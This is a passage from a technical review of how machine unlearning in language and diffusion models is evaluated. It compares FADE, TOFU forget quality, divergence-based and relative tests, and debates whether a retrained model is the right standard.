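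Khan and colleagues also measured how closely each unlearned model matched the retrained model's accuracies on the forget and retain sets, and the results depended heavily on the learning rate. At 10^−5, most methods barely changed the model, and for one of the systems the method with the lowest forget accuracy generally came closest to the retrained model's accuracies. At 10^−4, the ranking was almost exactly reversed, because most methods had pushed forget accuracy far below the retrained model's and damaged retain accuracy as well. A comparison of unlearning methods at a single learning rate may therefore reflect the rate as much as the methods.

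### From likelihoods to denoising errors

The version of the paper that Cho and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference covers only text. Their longer version extends FADE to diffusion models by using the models' denoising errors in place of exact probabilities. They take a picture that one of the models has generated, add a known amount of random noise, and have both models predict what that noise was. A model that considers the picture likely should make a smaller error. They repeat this at 100 noise levels and combine the results:

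log(P_retrained(x) / P_unlearned(x)) ≈ Σ γ_t × (error_unlearned(t) − error_retrained(t))

Each error is the squared difference between the true noise and the predicted noise at level t. The weights γ_t depend only on how much noise the diffusion process adds at each step.

The formula comes from an upper bound on the NLL that diffusion models minimise during training. Part of the bound depends only on the noise schedule, so it is the same for both models and cancels when the two bounds are subtracted. Cho and colleagues assume that the part for the final step, from a slightly noisy picture to a clean one, is also about the same for both. The rest of the bound consists of the weighted denoising errors.

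Cho and colleagues must also assume that the bound is about equally far above the true NLL for both models. Suppose the bounds are 1,000 for the retrained model and 1,100 for the unlearned one, while the true NLLs are 980 and 1,040. The formula would give a difference of 100 when the correct value is 60. They argue that the assumption is reasonable because the models have the same architecture and mostly the same training data. It seems safer for two retrained models than for a retrained model and an unlearned one, because unlearning deliberately changes how a model denoises certain pictures.

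If the mismatch between the bounds were the same for every picture, it would cancel out when FADE's two averages are added, because it would raise one by as much as it lowered the other. But FADE takes the absolute value of each average first, which can prevent the cancellation. Say both true averages are 10, and the mismatch adds 30 to one and subtracts 30 from the other. The estimates are then 40 and −20, which still add up to the true total of 20, but with absolute values the score becomes 60. Cho and colleagues say that negative estimates occur, particularly with diffusion models, so part of a large image score could come from the approximation.

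### Results on UnlearnCanvas

Cho and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 on all of UnlearnCanvas, then used four published methods with their default settings to unlearn the Monet, Picasso and Van Gogh styles, one at a time. In the table, "UA" means unlearn accuracy and "SHS" means Scissorhands. The FADE scores in the "Retrained" row compare two models retrained with different seeds.

| Model | Monet UA | Monet FADE | Picasso UA | Picasso FADE | Van Gogh UA | Van Gogh FADE |
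|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 84.4 | 0% | 86.0 | 0% | 108.2 |
| Retrained | 100% | 0.27 | 99% | 1.03 | 99% | 1.92 |
| EDiff | 99% | 334.7 | 100% | 341.5 | 98% | 327.8 |
| ESD | 100% | 180.9 | 100% | 176.3 | 100% | 209.4 |
| SalUn | 74% | 214.6 | 89% | 213.3 | 26% | 216.9 |
| SHS | 77% | 171.6 | 97% | 186.2 | 88% | 149.2 |

Every method increased the distance for every style. ESD has perfect unlearn accuracy for Monet, but its FADE is more than twice the original model's. EDiff does worst, at three to four times the original score. Large distances are to be expected, since both methods produce nearly styleless pictures.

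SalUn's result for Van Gogh is harder to explain, because the classifier still recognises the style in 74% of the pictures, yet the model's FADE is twice the original model's. SalUn must have changed something besides the style or made the approximation less accurate.

SHS comes closest to the retrained model for Monet and Van Gogh, but a developer would have good reason not to choose it. The classifier recognised only 45% and 51% of SHS's pictures in the styles it was supposed to keep, compared with 98% for the original model. These FADE scores don't include that damage because they cover only prompts for the forgotten style. Cho and colleagues point out that FADE can also be calculated on the retain set, which would help detect it.

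### What the image models were compared with

The retrained models in this experiment were trained without any of the three painters, while each unlearned model had only one removed. An unlearned model without Monet can still produce the benchmark's Picasso and Van Gogh styles and may draw on them when a prompt names Monet, which the retrained models can't do. Even a perfect unlearning method might therefore fail to reach the floor, which was measured between two models that both lack all three styles. Each floor also comes from a single pair of models, so the experiment doesn't show how much it would vary with other seeds.

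In *TILDE*, George, Murata and colleagues (2026) avoid the mismatch by training a separate reference model for each painter, leaving out only that painter's style. They did this for three styles, and they call building such references the main practical challenge of using FADE. The table compares their average scores with those of Cho and colleagues for the methods both groups tested.

| Method | Average FADE, Cho and colleagues | Average FADE, George and colleagues |
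|---|---|---|
| EDiff | 335 | 287 |
| ESD | 189 | 200 or 254, depending on the variant |
| SHS | 169 | 150 |

The two groups get similar numbers and the same order, which suggests that leaving out three styles instead of one accounts for little of the distance. The agreement also shows that a separate group can reproduce FADE scores reasonably well.

Both groups' retrained models start from the public version of Stable Diffusion, which had probably already learned the real painters' styles, so the retraining left out only the benchmark's imitations. George and colleagues found that these imitations differ considerably from the real paintings in colour, brushwork and composition, and that the benchmark's classifier often fails on pictures in the painter's actual style. Some of the pictures counted towards the retrained models' unlearn accuracy of 99% or more could therefore be ones that a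 person would recognise as Van Goghs. TOFU largely avoids this problem because the authors in its dataset are fictional.

George and colleagues also tested more methods, and the FADE scores vary widely. MACE removed the target styles completely in their accuracy tests, but its average FADE is 67,370. It also lost nearly all ability to draw unrelated things, with an accuracy of 1%. UCE has the second-lowest FADE of eleven methods, at 138, but an unlearn accuracy of only 29%. (The accuracies cover cartoons, Van Gogh and Monet, while the FADE scores cover Van Gogh, Picasso and Monet, so the two aren't strictly comparable.) A model can therefore have a low FADE score even if it has mostly kept the style, just as the original model scores better than all four methods in the earlier table.

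Their own method, TILDE, has the lowest score, at 130. It is an attempt to specify the desired output distribution before choosing how to train:

P_target(x) ∝ P_original(x) × exp(−E(x))

The penalty E(x) is zero for pictures that show little sign of the unwanted concept and rises steeply as the sign gets stronger. Pictures with zero penalty keep the same probabilities relative to one another. In the Varga example, this would amount to removing "beekeeper" and rescaling "teacher" and "nurse" to 67% and 33%.

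A score of 130 is still high compared with the original model's average of 93 in Cho and colleagues' experiment, although the two experiments differ in other ways. The target may explain part of the distance, because it keeps the original model's relative probabilities for the remaining pictures, and a retrained model's may differ. When the prompt names Van Gogh, most of the original model's pictures are in the style to be removed, and reweighting the few others is unlikely to reproduce the style that a retrained model would produce instead.

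## Whether a large distance means the data is still remembered

George and colleagues write that a lower FADE score indicates "closer alignment to genuine unlearning". A high score means the model is far from the retrained one, which can happen because it still remembers the data, but also because it refuses to answer or because unlearning has damaged it.

Answers to the Varga question, for example, fall into three kinds: the secret ("beekeeper"), any other job, and a refusal. The retrained model never saw Varga's biography but still guesses the secret 2% of the time. The original model gives the secret in 90% of its answers. A third model, which has undergone unlearning, refuses almost every time.

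| Answer | Retrained | Original | Refusing | Adds to the original model's distance | Adds to the refusing model's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | 2% | 90% | 0.1% | 3.35 | 0.06 |
| Another job | 97% | 9% | 0.9% | 2.09 | 4.50 |
| Refusal | 1% | 1% | 99% | 0 | 4.50 |
| Total | | | | 5.44 | 9.06 |

An answer with probability p under one model and q under the other adds (p − q) × ln(p / q) to the distance. The sum over all answers is the two-way divergence that Cho and colleagues estimate with FADE.

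By this measure, the refusing model is much further from the retrained model than the original is, although it reveals the secret in only one of every 1,000 answers and the original reveals it in nine of every ten. The secret accounts for 62% of the original model's distance and less than 1% of the refusing model's. Damage can increase the distance even more. If the refusing model produced gibberish instead of refusals, and the retrained model produced such gibberish once in a million answers, the distance would double to about 18, even though the secret would be as rare as before. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which Khan and colleagues used, has an upper limit but gives the same order, at 0.48 for the original model and 0.64 for the refusing one.

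The distance is a valid measure for someone who defines unlearning as matching a retrained model, and by that definition the refusing model fails badly. But it combines the effects of residual memorisation, refusal and damage, so someone who mainly wants to know whether the secret can still get out would rank these two models in the wrong order by using it.

### Separating leaks from other errors

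One remedy is to report two numbers. Block and colleagues treat the original model's distribution as a mixture of a retain distribution, which unlearning should recover, and a forget distribution, which it should remove. They then define

Retain Error = Σ P_retain(x) × ln(P_retain(x) / P_unlearned(x))

Forget Error = Σ P_forget(x) × |P_retain(x) − P_unlearned(x)|

where the sums run over all possible answers x. The Retain Error is the retrained-side half of the two-way divergence. The Forget Error looks only at the answers that the forget set would teach, and measures how far the model's probability for them is from the correct one.

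In the Varga example, we can use the retrained model's answers as the retain distribution and the secret alone as the forget distribution. The original model has a Retain Error of 2.23 and a Forget Error of 0.88, while the refusing model has a Retain Error of 4.55 and a Forget Error of 0.019. These numbers describe the models much better than 5.44 and 9.06 do, because they show that the original model has a large error on the secret and that nearly all of the refusing model's error is elsewhere.

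A small Retain Error on its own is weak evidence of forgetting. A model that gives the secret in 10% of its answers, another job in 89% and a refusal in 1% has a Retain Error of 0.05. A model that gives the secret in 2% of its answers and refuses in 9% has a slightly higher Retain Error, 0.06, yet only the first model leaks more than the retrained one. Block and colleagues prove a more general version of this for a family of methods that leave the original model unchanged and reweight its outputs, using a classifier trained to tell retain text from forget text. A good classifier guarantees a small Retain Error, but the guaranteed limit on the Forget Error rises in proportion to how sharply the forget distribution peaks, and they construct cases in which the error itself grows that way. Private facts are likely to produce such peaks, since a model that has memorised someone's address puts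 nearly all its probability on one answer.

The Forget Error uses an absolute value, so it doesn't show whether a model leaks the secret too often or too rarely. A model that outputs the secret 3.9% of the time is as far from 2% as the refusing model, so both have an error of 0.019, even though the first leaks nearly twice as often as it should and the refusing model hardly leaks at all. Reporting the signed difference would fix this.

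It is harder to decide which answers belong to the forget distribution. The example treats the secret as a single answer, but a language model can word it in many ways. An evaluator could compare the two models' probabilities for the training sentence, which would have exposed the TOFU model that still recited its training data after gradient ascent. But this again scores one fixed text, and a model that had only learned to avoid that sentence would do well.

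Block and colleagues defined two errors to separate damage from forgetting, but they can't compute either in their experiments with language models. They use TOFU's forget quality and several measures of usefulness instead. On the 5% forget set, an RMU model had an average p-value of 0.53, well above the usual threshold for a pass, but its answers about real authors had no measurable word overlap with the correct ones. Forget quality therefore can't be used to distinguish damage from forgetting here.

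### Allowing for training noise

Part of any distance comes from chance. Cho and colleagues allow for this by measuring the distance between two retrained models, but the unlearned model has another source of variation because it inherits quirks from the original model.

Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, measured this inherited variation. They trained image classifiers with 75 different training seeds and ran each unlearning method ten times on each classifier, with a new unlearning seed each time. Researchers commonly repeat only the second step, starting every run from the same trained model. If an evaluator uses I trained models and J unlearning runs on each, the variance of the average score is

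(training variance + unlearning variance / J) / I

Increasing J shrinks only the second term. For UNSIR, a method that uses artificial noise to overwrite a class of images, training contributed an average of 38.6 to the variance in accuracy on the forgotten class, and unlearning contributed 22.9. A single run therefore has a standard deviation of about 7.8 percentage points. Averaging ten unlearning runs from one trained model reduces this only to 6.4, and adding more runs cannot bring it below 6.2. Averaging one run from each of ten trained models reduces it to 2.5.

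The problem is most serious for methods with no randomness. Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) shrinks the weights that matter more to the forget set than to the retain set. After Lanyon and colleagues corrected an error in its published code, SSD gave the same result every time it started from the same model, so repeated runs from one model would make its results look perfectly precise. Across different trained models, accuracy on the forgotten class after SSD had a standard deviation of about 21 points. They kept the settings chosen for the old code, and better settings might reduce this variation.

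Across most of the methods Lanyon and colleagues tested, the starting model affected results more than the unlearning seed or the seed of the retrained baseline. One exception was training on random labels for one subclass, where unlearning seeds accounted for a variance of 43 and training seeds for 7, although this method usually gave steady results on whole classes. The study measured accuracies, so applying the finding to output distributions is an inference. If it holds there, a floor measured between retrained models understates how much an unlearned model's distance could change with a different starting model.

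They also ran a small test on TOFU's 1% forget set with a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model and five training seeds. For gradient ascent and at least one other method, forget quality covered nearly the whole range from 0 to 1. Each training seed had only one unlearning run, so they couldn't tell whether training or unlearning caused the spread. Some of the spread also comes from the p-value itself, because a modest change in the model can turn a near-perfect score into a failure. With 40 questions, a largest gap of 5 questions between the two models gives a p-value of about 0.92, and a gap of 13 gives 0.03.

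Retraining with more seeds can show that a distance is more than variation between seeds, but not what caused it. If a second retrained model gave the secret 3% of the time and another job 96% of the time, its distance from the first would be 0.004. Both 5.44 and 9.06 are far larger than that, and the refusing model still has the larger distance.

### Building a tolerance into the standard

The formal (ε, δ) definition of unlearning already allows for small differences between the two procedures. For a chosen ε, the smallest δ that satisfies one direction of the definition is the *hockey-stick divergence*:

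HS(P ‖ Q) = Σ max(P(x) − e^ε × Q(x), 0)

The hockey-stick divergence adds up the amount by which an outcome's probability under P exceeds e^ε times its probability under Q, counting only outcomes where it does. It is named for the graph of max(t − e^ε, 0), where t is the ratio of the two probabilities. The graph is flat up to e^ε and then rises in a straight line, like a hockey stick. At ε = 0 the divergence is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability.

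Triantafillou and colleagues stress that the definition concerns distributions over trained models, but the formula works equally well for the answers in the Varga example. With ε = 1, δ must be at least 0.85 for the original model to count as close to the retrained model, and at least 0.96 for the refusing model. With δ = 0, ε must be at least 3.8 for the original model and 4.7 for the refusing model. A tolerance allows for small differences of every kind, but it doesn't distinguish a large difference due to memory from one due to refusal.

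*Attribute-to-Delete* (2024) notes that researchers have proved (ε, δ) guarantees for convex models, and for other models only by altering the training or assuming idealised conditions. Most other work has to test by experiment whether the definition holds. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) do this in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, and their test avoids some of the problems with distances. They set aside several batches of data, add a random half of them to the training set, and then have the unlearning method remove that half. An auditor examines the unlearned model and guesses which batches it had trained on. If the method works, the model should resemble one trained on none of the batches, whichever half they added, so the auditor should be right about half the time. A higher success rate gives a lower bound on ε.

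For two methods with proven guarantees, the lower limits on ε were very small. For fine-tuning on the retain set, gradient ascent, and other methods without guarantees, they often exceeded 50 or 60. An ε of 50 allows one procedure to make some outcome about 5 × 10^21 times as likely as the other, so it is effectively no guarantee. The small limits are weaker evidence, because a better auditor might have guessed more accurately.

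The auditor detects information about the removed data. If unlearning produced the same gibberish whichever batches it removed, the gibberish would not help the auditor. A model that refused only when asked about people in the removed batches would do badly, because the refusals would show whose data had been there. The audit does not measure damage to the model, so a method could pass by replacing every model with the same blank one. Sarmasarkar and colleagues define success as resembling the output of some procedure that uses only the retain set, and producing a blank model is such a procedure. An evaluator would therefore need a separate test of usefulness. The audit also requires many rounds of training and unlearning. Sarmasarkar and colleagues ran it on the CIFAR-100 image collection and on Shakespeare's text, which is a much smaller job than auditing a large chatbot.

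### Asking which model is closer

Another way to interpret the distance between the unlearned and retrained models is a relative test, which compares it with the distance between the unlearned and original models. In *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*, Ribero, Schrab and Gretton prefer this to an ordinary two-sample test, which checks only whether samples from the unlearned and retrained models come from the same distribution.

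They used a small image classifier and the CIFAR-10 collection, with ten randomly chosen images as the forget set. They produced 5,000 models with each method and ran every test ten times, on 500 models at a time. For comparison, they retrained models without the ten images but with a batch size of 256 instead of 128, or for 5 passes through the data instead of 10. These models can't have memorized the images, so a useful test of forgetting should pass them. The table shows how often the tests found a failure.

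| Method | Two-sample test, ε = 0 | Two-sample test, ε = 0.1 | Relative test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained with a larger batch size | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| Retrained for half as long | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Training on random labels | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pruning | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| SSD | 100% | 10% | 100% |

The two-sample columns use the hockey-stick divergence. At ε = 0, the test rejected every model, including both kinds of retrained model. Most of the other two-sample tests did the same, and the one exception rejected few models of any kind. With a tolerance of 0.1, the hockey-stick test always rejected the models retrained for half as long and never rejected those trained on random labels. Its rejections reflected differences in training but were counted as failures to forget.

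Ideally, the test would ask whether the unlearned model matches any of the models that someone could have retrained, whatever the batch size or length of training. Ribero and colleagues consider this option but say that building a practical test of that kind remains an open problem. They instead base the relative test on a *three-sample test* from *A Test of Relative Similarity For Model Selection in Generative Models* (2015), which introduced it for deciding which of two generative models produces samples closer to real data. (A further motive is a theorem that gradient-based unlearning methods can't in general match a retrained model if they ignore how the original was trained.)

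The distance in this test is the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD). The evaluator chooses a function that scores how similar two samples are, and calculates

MMD² = average similarity within group 1 + average similarity within group 2 − 2 × average similarity between the groups

The test then takes the MMD² between the unlearned and retrained models, subtracts the MMD² between the unlearned and original models, and divides the result by the standard error. A large positive value means that the unlearned models are closer to the originals than to the retrained ones, which counts as a failure.

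This solved the problem with batch size and training time, since all the retrained models passed. Models unlearned with pruning and SSD were usually indistinguishable from retrained models by the hockey-stick test at ε = 0.1, but the relative test always placed them nearer the original. This can happen because ten images out of about 45,000 hardly change a classifier, so the original and retrained models are very similar. A method that does almost nothing can then be close to both, and only a relative test would reveal that it had done so little.

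A pass is weaker evidence than a failure. The test counts unlearning as successful unless there is enough evidence against it, so a tie is a pass. A model that failed to unlearn may also pass if the evaluator has too few samples.

A model can also pass while behaving like neither the original nor the retrained model, as the refusing model does in the Varga example. Its two-way divergence is 10.81 from the original model and 9.06 from the retrained one. It passes because it is closer to the retrained model, although it is far from both.

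The verdict also depends on the choice of distance. By total variation, the refusing model is exactly 0.98 from each of the other two. If two answers have a similarity of 1 when they are of the same kind and 0 otherwise, its squared MMD is 1.88 from the retrained model and 1.78 from the original, so with enough samples it would fail. The logarithms in the two-way divergence give great weight to the secret, which is 900 times rarer under the refusing model than under the original. MMD depends on absolute differences in probability, and the refusing model gives the usual answer 96 percentage points less often than the retrained model does, but only 90 points less often than the original.

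### Measures of text that disagree

The CIFAR-10 experiment compared large numbers of classifiers, each summarised by ten numbers. Nobody is likely to train 5,000 large language models for a test, but an evaluator could sample answers from one original, one retrained and one unlearned model and apply the same idea to the text. The evaluator would then need to measure how similar two texts are, usually by running each through another language model, the encoder, and comparing the lists of numbers it produces.

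Research on text generation suggests that the results could depend heavily on the choice of measure. In *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, Franca and Tong (2026) used six distributional measures to compare text from twelve trained generators with web pages from the OpenWebText collection. Four generators came first on at least one measure. The same thing happened on a second collection, LM1B, with a partly different set of generators.

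Franca and Tong also built several deliberately incoherent generators, including one that draws common words at random and then repeats the whole sequence. On LM1B, this generator's MMD from real text was 0.41, better than the 0.48 of Duo, the trained model with the best average rank. On MAUVE, another widely used measure, where 1 means a perfect match, Duo scored 0.79 and the random-word generator 0.004. An evaluator who relied on that version of MMD might therefore prefer an unlearned model that had collapsed into random words to one that still wrote English.

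The encoder seems to matter more than the formula. When Franca and Tong kept the encoder fixed, MAUVE, MMD and two other measures ranked the generators almost identically. Changing the encoder moved one model from second place to ninth. But the formula can still matter. *MAUVE* (2021) reports that the measured quality of generated text fell with length, as expected, while a Fréchet distance calculated from the same kind of language-model features sometimes improved.

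These measures can also change with the size of the sample. In *SOL*, Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026) found that MAUVE's score for one model and dataset depended on how many texts they used and how many clusters they sorted them into. With the standard number of clusters, the score had not settled even at 5,000 texts, whereas Cho and colleagues draw 100 answers per question.

All of these experiments compare generated text with human writing, so they are only indirect evidence about comparing an unlearned model with a retrained one. The unlearning task may well be harder, because the difference that matters can be a single word. Kornhardt and colleagues replaced words at the beginning of a text with random ones, and MAUVE in its usual form did not detect the change. That form represents each text by the encoder's state at the last word, so it could presumably also miss a forgotten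 name at the beginning. Their own measure, SOL, uses the encoder's state at every word and did detect the change. FADE uses the two models' own probabilities instead of an encoder. A single changed name can have a large effect on it, but so can an unusual phrasing that reveals nothing.

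## Whether the retrained model is the right standard

FADE, TOFU's forget quality and the relative tests all treat the retrained model as the correct answer. The reasoning behind this has three steps:

1. Unlearning means removing the forget set's influence on the model.
2. A retrained model shows how the model would behave without that influence.
3. So the closer an unlearned model comes to a retrained one, the better the unlearning.

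People who reject the conclusion usually reject one of the first two steps. Some want to control what a model outputs, regardless of what influence remains inside it. Others doubt that "the retrained model" is defined well enough to serve as a reference.

### Removal and suppression

Removal takes the data's effect out of the model, while suppression keeps certain content out of its answers. Either can happen without the other. A filter that blocks the word "beekeeper" hides the occupation of Varga's mother but leaves the model unchanged. A model retrained without Varga's biography may still give the right answer if a newspaper interview in the retain set mentions the mother's beekeeping. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) argues that treating the two aims as interchangeable causes confusion about what unlearning can do for legal compliance.

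Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* that much of what researchers call unlearning is suppression or something close to it. They classify gradient ascent and NPO as methods that lower the likelihood of chosen outputs, and RMU as one that scrambles the model's internal representations. Other methods overwrite facts with replacements, train the model to refuse, or leave the weights unchanged and filter the model's outputs.

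Yoon and colleagues draw their evidence from other people's studies. Rephrasing or translating a question often brings back supposedly forgotten content, and so can a little more fine-tuning or rounding the weights. Benchmarks also encourage suppression. WMDP has no retrained model, and several later papers use TOFU without one and count any failure to reproduce the reference answer as forgetting. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* similarly places most gradient-based methods at the lowest of three levels, "behavioral suppression", and *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) describes existing methods as producing an "illusion of forgetting". This is good evidence that common methods fail to remove data, but it doesn't show how many papers wrongly claim removal, because Yoon and colleagues don't count them.

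The difference matters most when the data taught the model a skill. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a model on another company's mathematical reasoning traces without permission and later has to remove them. If the model refuses to answer the problems in those traces, it passes the usual tests but is still better at mathematics than if it had never trained on them. Under the strict definition, it must lose whatever part of the skill a retrained model would lack. A method that deliberately preserves that part may be useful, but it isn't unlearning by their definition.

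They recommend that anyone claiming removal report a reference model and where it came from, and measure both forgetting and general usefulness against it. They also recommend using new problems to test for skills that the forget set may have taught, and trying to recover the forgotten material by further training. Researchers who only want to control outputs can skip the retrained model, provided they don't call their goal removal.

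Their definition lets an evaluator compare models by their behaviour instead of their weights, so a filter that reproduced the retrained model's answers exactly would count as approximate unlearning. Yet they class filters as a different kind of intervention because the model's weights still contain the data.

### When a developer wants something else

*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) defines *untraining* as matching a model retrained without a particular forget set, and *unlearning* as matching a model that never saw any example of the concept or behaviour that the forget set represents. Yoon and colleagues reserve "unlearning" for almost exactly what Triantafillou and colleagues call untraining, so readers need to check which meaning a paper uses.

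A model can match the retrained model perfectly and still contain dangerous knowledge. Suppose a developer's forget set has 1,000 virology papers, but the training data contained 50,000 similar ones. A model retrained without the 1,000 would contain nearly as much virology knowledge as the original. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that the forget sets in language-model research may not have been in the training data. In that case, the original model already is the retrained model, and meeting the standard requires no change.

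They also warn against judging this kind of work by membership tests, which are meant to detect whether a model was trained on particular examples. A model could pass these tests for all 1,000 papers and still retain their contents from the other 49,000. The same problem arises with corrupted data when the developer has found only some of the bad examples. Methods built for untraining fail badly in this case because they don't generalise to the ones the developer missed.

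A model retrained without virology papers might still infer some of the answers from general biology, so a deployer may want the unlearned model to reveal even less. The sensible target is then a limit on how much the model reveals, and its distance from the retrained model doesn't matter. The table matches some common goals with targets and measurements.

| Goal | Target | Useful measurements |
|---|---|---|
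| Delete one person's records | A model retrained without those records | FADE; membership tests, compared with the retrained model |
| Remove a corrupted pattern known from a few examples | A model trained without any example of the pattern | Tests on examples outside the forget set |
| Keep weapons knowledge from users | A ceiling on leaks, possibly below the retrained model's rate | leak@k; the binary leakage bound; reworded questions |
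| Stop a model from reciting a book | A ceiling on word-for-word copying | Repeated sampling; extraction strength |

One model often can't both match the retrained model and suppress certain answers. Cong and colleagues prove this with a simple bound. Let ρ be the probability that the retrained model gives to some set of answers, and suppose a suppression method produces a model that gives the same set a probability of at most α, where α is less than ρ. The total variation distance between the two models is then at least ρ − α, because total variation is the largest difference in probability over any set of answers, and the models differ by at least ρ − α on this one.

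For example, if the newspaper interview leads a retrained model to answer "beekeeper" 70% of the time, and suppression cuts this to 1%, the distance is at least 0.69 and the KL divergence from the retrained model is at least 2.6, however well the method handles everything else.

Suppressing fewer answers reduces this damage but leaks more of the forgotten information. If a method penalises only the training sentence, the model can still paraphrase it. Penalising everything about bees also removes answers that the retained data supports. Cong and colleagues call this the *suppression-scope dilemma*. They also note that refusing or spreading answers evenly is the right target only when the retrained model would do the same.

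### What a model without the data would be

For a known forget set and a fixed training procedure, the claim that a retrained model shows the absence of influence is close to true by definition. Researchers define how strongly a model has memorised a training example as

(probability of the example's answer after training with it) − (probability after training without it)

If the original Varga model gives the secret 90% of the time and the retrained one does so 2% of the time, the score is 88 percentage points. This definition of "influence" therefore depends on the retrained model. Triantafillou and colleagues observe that when the score is near zero, the correct way to untrain the example is to leave the model unchanged.

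In practice, the forget set may be unknown. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a request may name a fact or an ability that came from records nobody can identify. A request may also concern something an assistant stored in its memory after deployment, which was never training data. In either case, there is no specific retrained model to use as the standard.

Even when the developer knows which text to remove, someone has to decide what counts as a copy. The filter that Liu and colleagues used accidentally missed near-copies, and they showed that someone could also evade such a filter deliberately. They built fine-tuning datasets that contained only short fragments or other disguised versions of a target text, with no long stretch of it, and models trained on them could still complete the target word for word. A model retrained after matching passages are removed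 might therefore still have learned the text.

### Two training orders, one target

A more technical objection concerns the order of training. Developers usually train a language model in stages, such as on general text, then instructions, then mathematics, then safety. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) examines whether one unlearning method can bring two models to the same retrained target when they were trained on the same data in different orders. The paper studies *local* methods, which use only gradients computed on the forget set, and assumes that the method has no access to the training history.

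Their proof concerns linear regression with more parameters than data. Each stage fits one dataset while a penalty keeps the weights close to those from the previous stage:

loss = ‖Xθ − y‖² + μ × ‖θ − θ_previous‖²

Here θ is the list of weights, X and y are the inputs and correct outputs, and μ sets the strength of the penalty. Training on dataset A and then B generally gives different weights from training on B and then A. Call the difference Δ₀. Both models then undergo gradient ascent on the same k forget-set examples with step size η. At each step the correct outputs contribute the same amount to both updates, so they cancel when one model is subtracted from the other. After t steps the difference is

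Δ_t = (I + M)^t × Δ₀, where M = (2η/k) × XᵀX

and X now holds the forget-set inputs. M stretches the part of Δ₀ that lies in the directions of those inputs and leaves the rest alone. With data from continuous distributions, the chance that this part is exactly zero is nil, so it grows exponentially. If the stretch is 10% per step, a difference of 0.001 becomes about 14 after 100 steps.

By the theorem, after enough steps, the average squared difference between the two models' predictions is at least c × (1 + ρ)^(2t), where c and this ρ are positive constants set by the data and the step size. If both models were within ε of the retrained model by this measure, they would be at most 4ε apart. Once the difference exceeds 4ε, at least one of them must be more than ε from the retrained model.

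This result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Gradient ascent on a squared error has no natural stopping point, so after enough steps both models will usually be far from any retrained model. Practitioners stop much earlier, when the bound may not yet apply. The corollary also assumes that both models have the same target. If the forget set were only part of a stage, retraining in each original order would give two different retrained models, and each unlearned model could be compared with the retrained model that shares its order.

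Yu and colleagues avoid the problem of two targets in their experiments. They fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on four datasets: instructions, TOFU, mathematics and refusals of unsafe requests. Only the position of the refusals changed; the other three datasets always came in the same order, so removing the refusals leaves the same training sequence in every case. They then unlearned the refusals for one pass through the data, using gradient ascent, NPO or SimNPO.

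The table gives the gradient ascent results for the two largest models. The forget score is the drop in the average log-probability of the refusal and 20 rephrasings of it. The other columns show the percentage-point change in accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Position of the refusal stage | Llama2-13B, forget score | Llama2-13B, GSM8K | Qwen2.5-14B, forget score | Qwen2.5-14B, GSM8K |
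|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.48 | +12.1 | 0.12 | +5.9 |
| Second | 0.33 | +19.3 | 1.37 | −7.5 |
| Third | 0.62 | +18.7 | 2.70 | −22.5 |
| Last | 0.15 | +36.2 | −0.86 | +0.7 |

The effect on GSM8K accuracy differs by 24 points between orders for the Llama model and by 28 for the Qwen model. Unlearning was usually slowest when it came straight after the refusal stage, a pattern Yu and colleagues call the *recency effect*. They mention one exception among the 15 combinations of model and method, but their results contain two. When the refusal stage came last for the Qwen model, gradient ascent even made refusals more likely.

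Models whose accuracy changed by different amounts may still have ended with similar accuracy. The Llama model improved at mathematics in all four orders, and most when it had just learned to refuse. It may have been refusing mathematics problems before the unlearning, which would have left it more accuracy to regain. Yu and colleagues also didn't produce the retrained model or measure any model's distance from it. They repeated the main experiment with several seeds only for small models, so chance may explain part of the spread among the largest ones. Still, some of the Llama models began with nearly identical predictions and then diverged, which is hard to explain by different starting scores.

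The order also affected what the models forgot. Yu and colleagues taught a three-billion-parameter Llama two phrasings of a compliant answer and one refusal, in all six possible orders, and then unlearned one of the compliant phrasings. In the two orders where the model had learned that phrasing first, the other compliant phrasing also became less likely. In the other four, only the targeted phrasing became less likely. A test that checks only one wording could therefore score models the same even if they have forgotten very different amounts.

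### A yardstick that methods can't always reach

Yu and colleagues conclude that a method can have at most two of three properties: using only the forget set, ignoring the training history, and matching a retrained model. They call retrain equivalence an "ill-posed" goal for local methods on models trained in stages. Their result doesn't cover methods that change the original training, come with certified guarantees, or use the retain set, as gradient difference does. But using the retain set isn't enough to match a retrained model, since gradient difference moved steadily away from the retrained model in Cho and colleagues' experiments.

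An unreachable target can still be a useful standard. Engineers compare heat engines with the Carnot limit, the highest efficiency that physics allows, although no real engine reaches it. Similarly, the distance between an unlearned model and its retrained counterpart is still informative even when no local method could reduce that distance to zero for every model. The result does undermine any promise that a particular method will match the retrained model regardless of the model it starts from.

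It also changes how to read a ranking of methods, because each score depends on both the method and one training history. Evaluators should therefore vary the order of training as well as the random seed. TOFU experiments normally unlearn the authors right after the model learns them, which is when Yu and colleagues found unlearning slowest. Data from an earlier stage might be easier to unlearn than TOFU results suggest, or unlearning it might do more damage elsewhere.

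Some critics object to using a retrained model as the target because it may invent an answer or repeat the deleted fact from another source. Yoon and colleagues accept both points but regard them as separate from removal. They argue that a deployer who wants the model to stay silent about facts it learned from authorised data is setting a policy about outputs, which needs its own test.

### Testing without a retrained model

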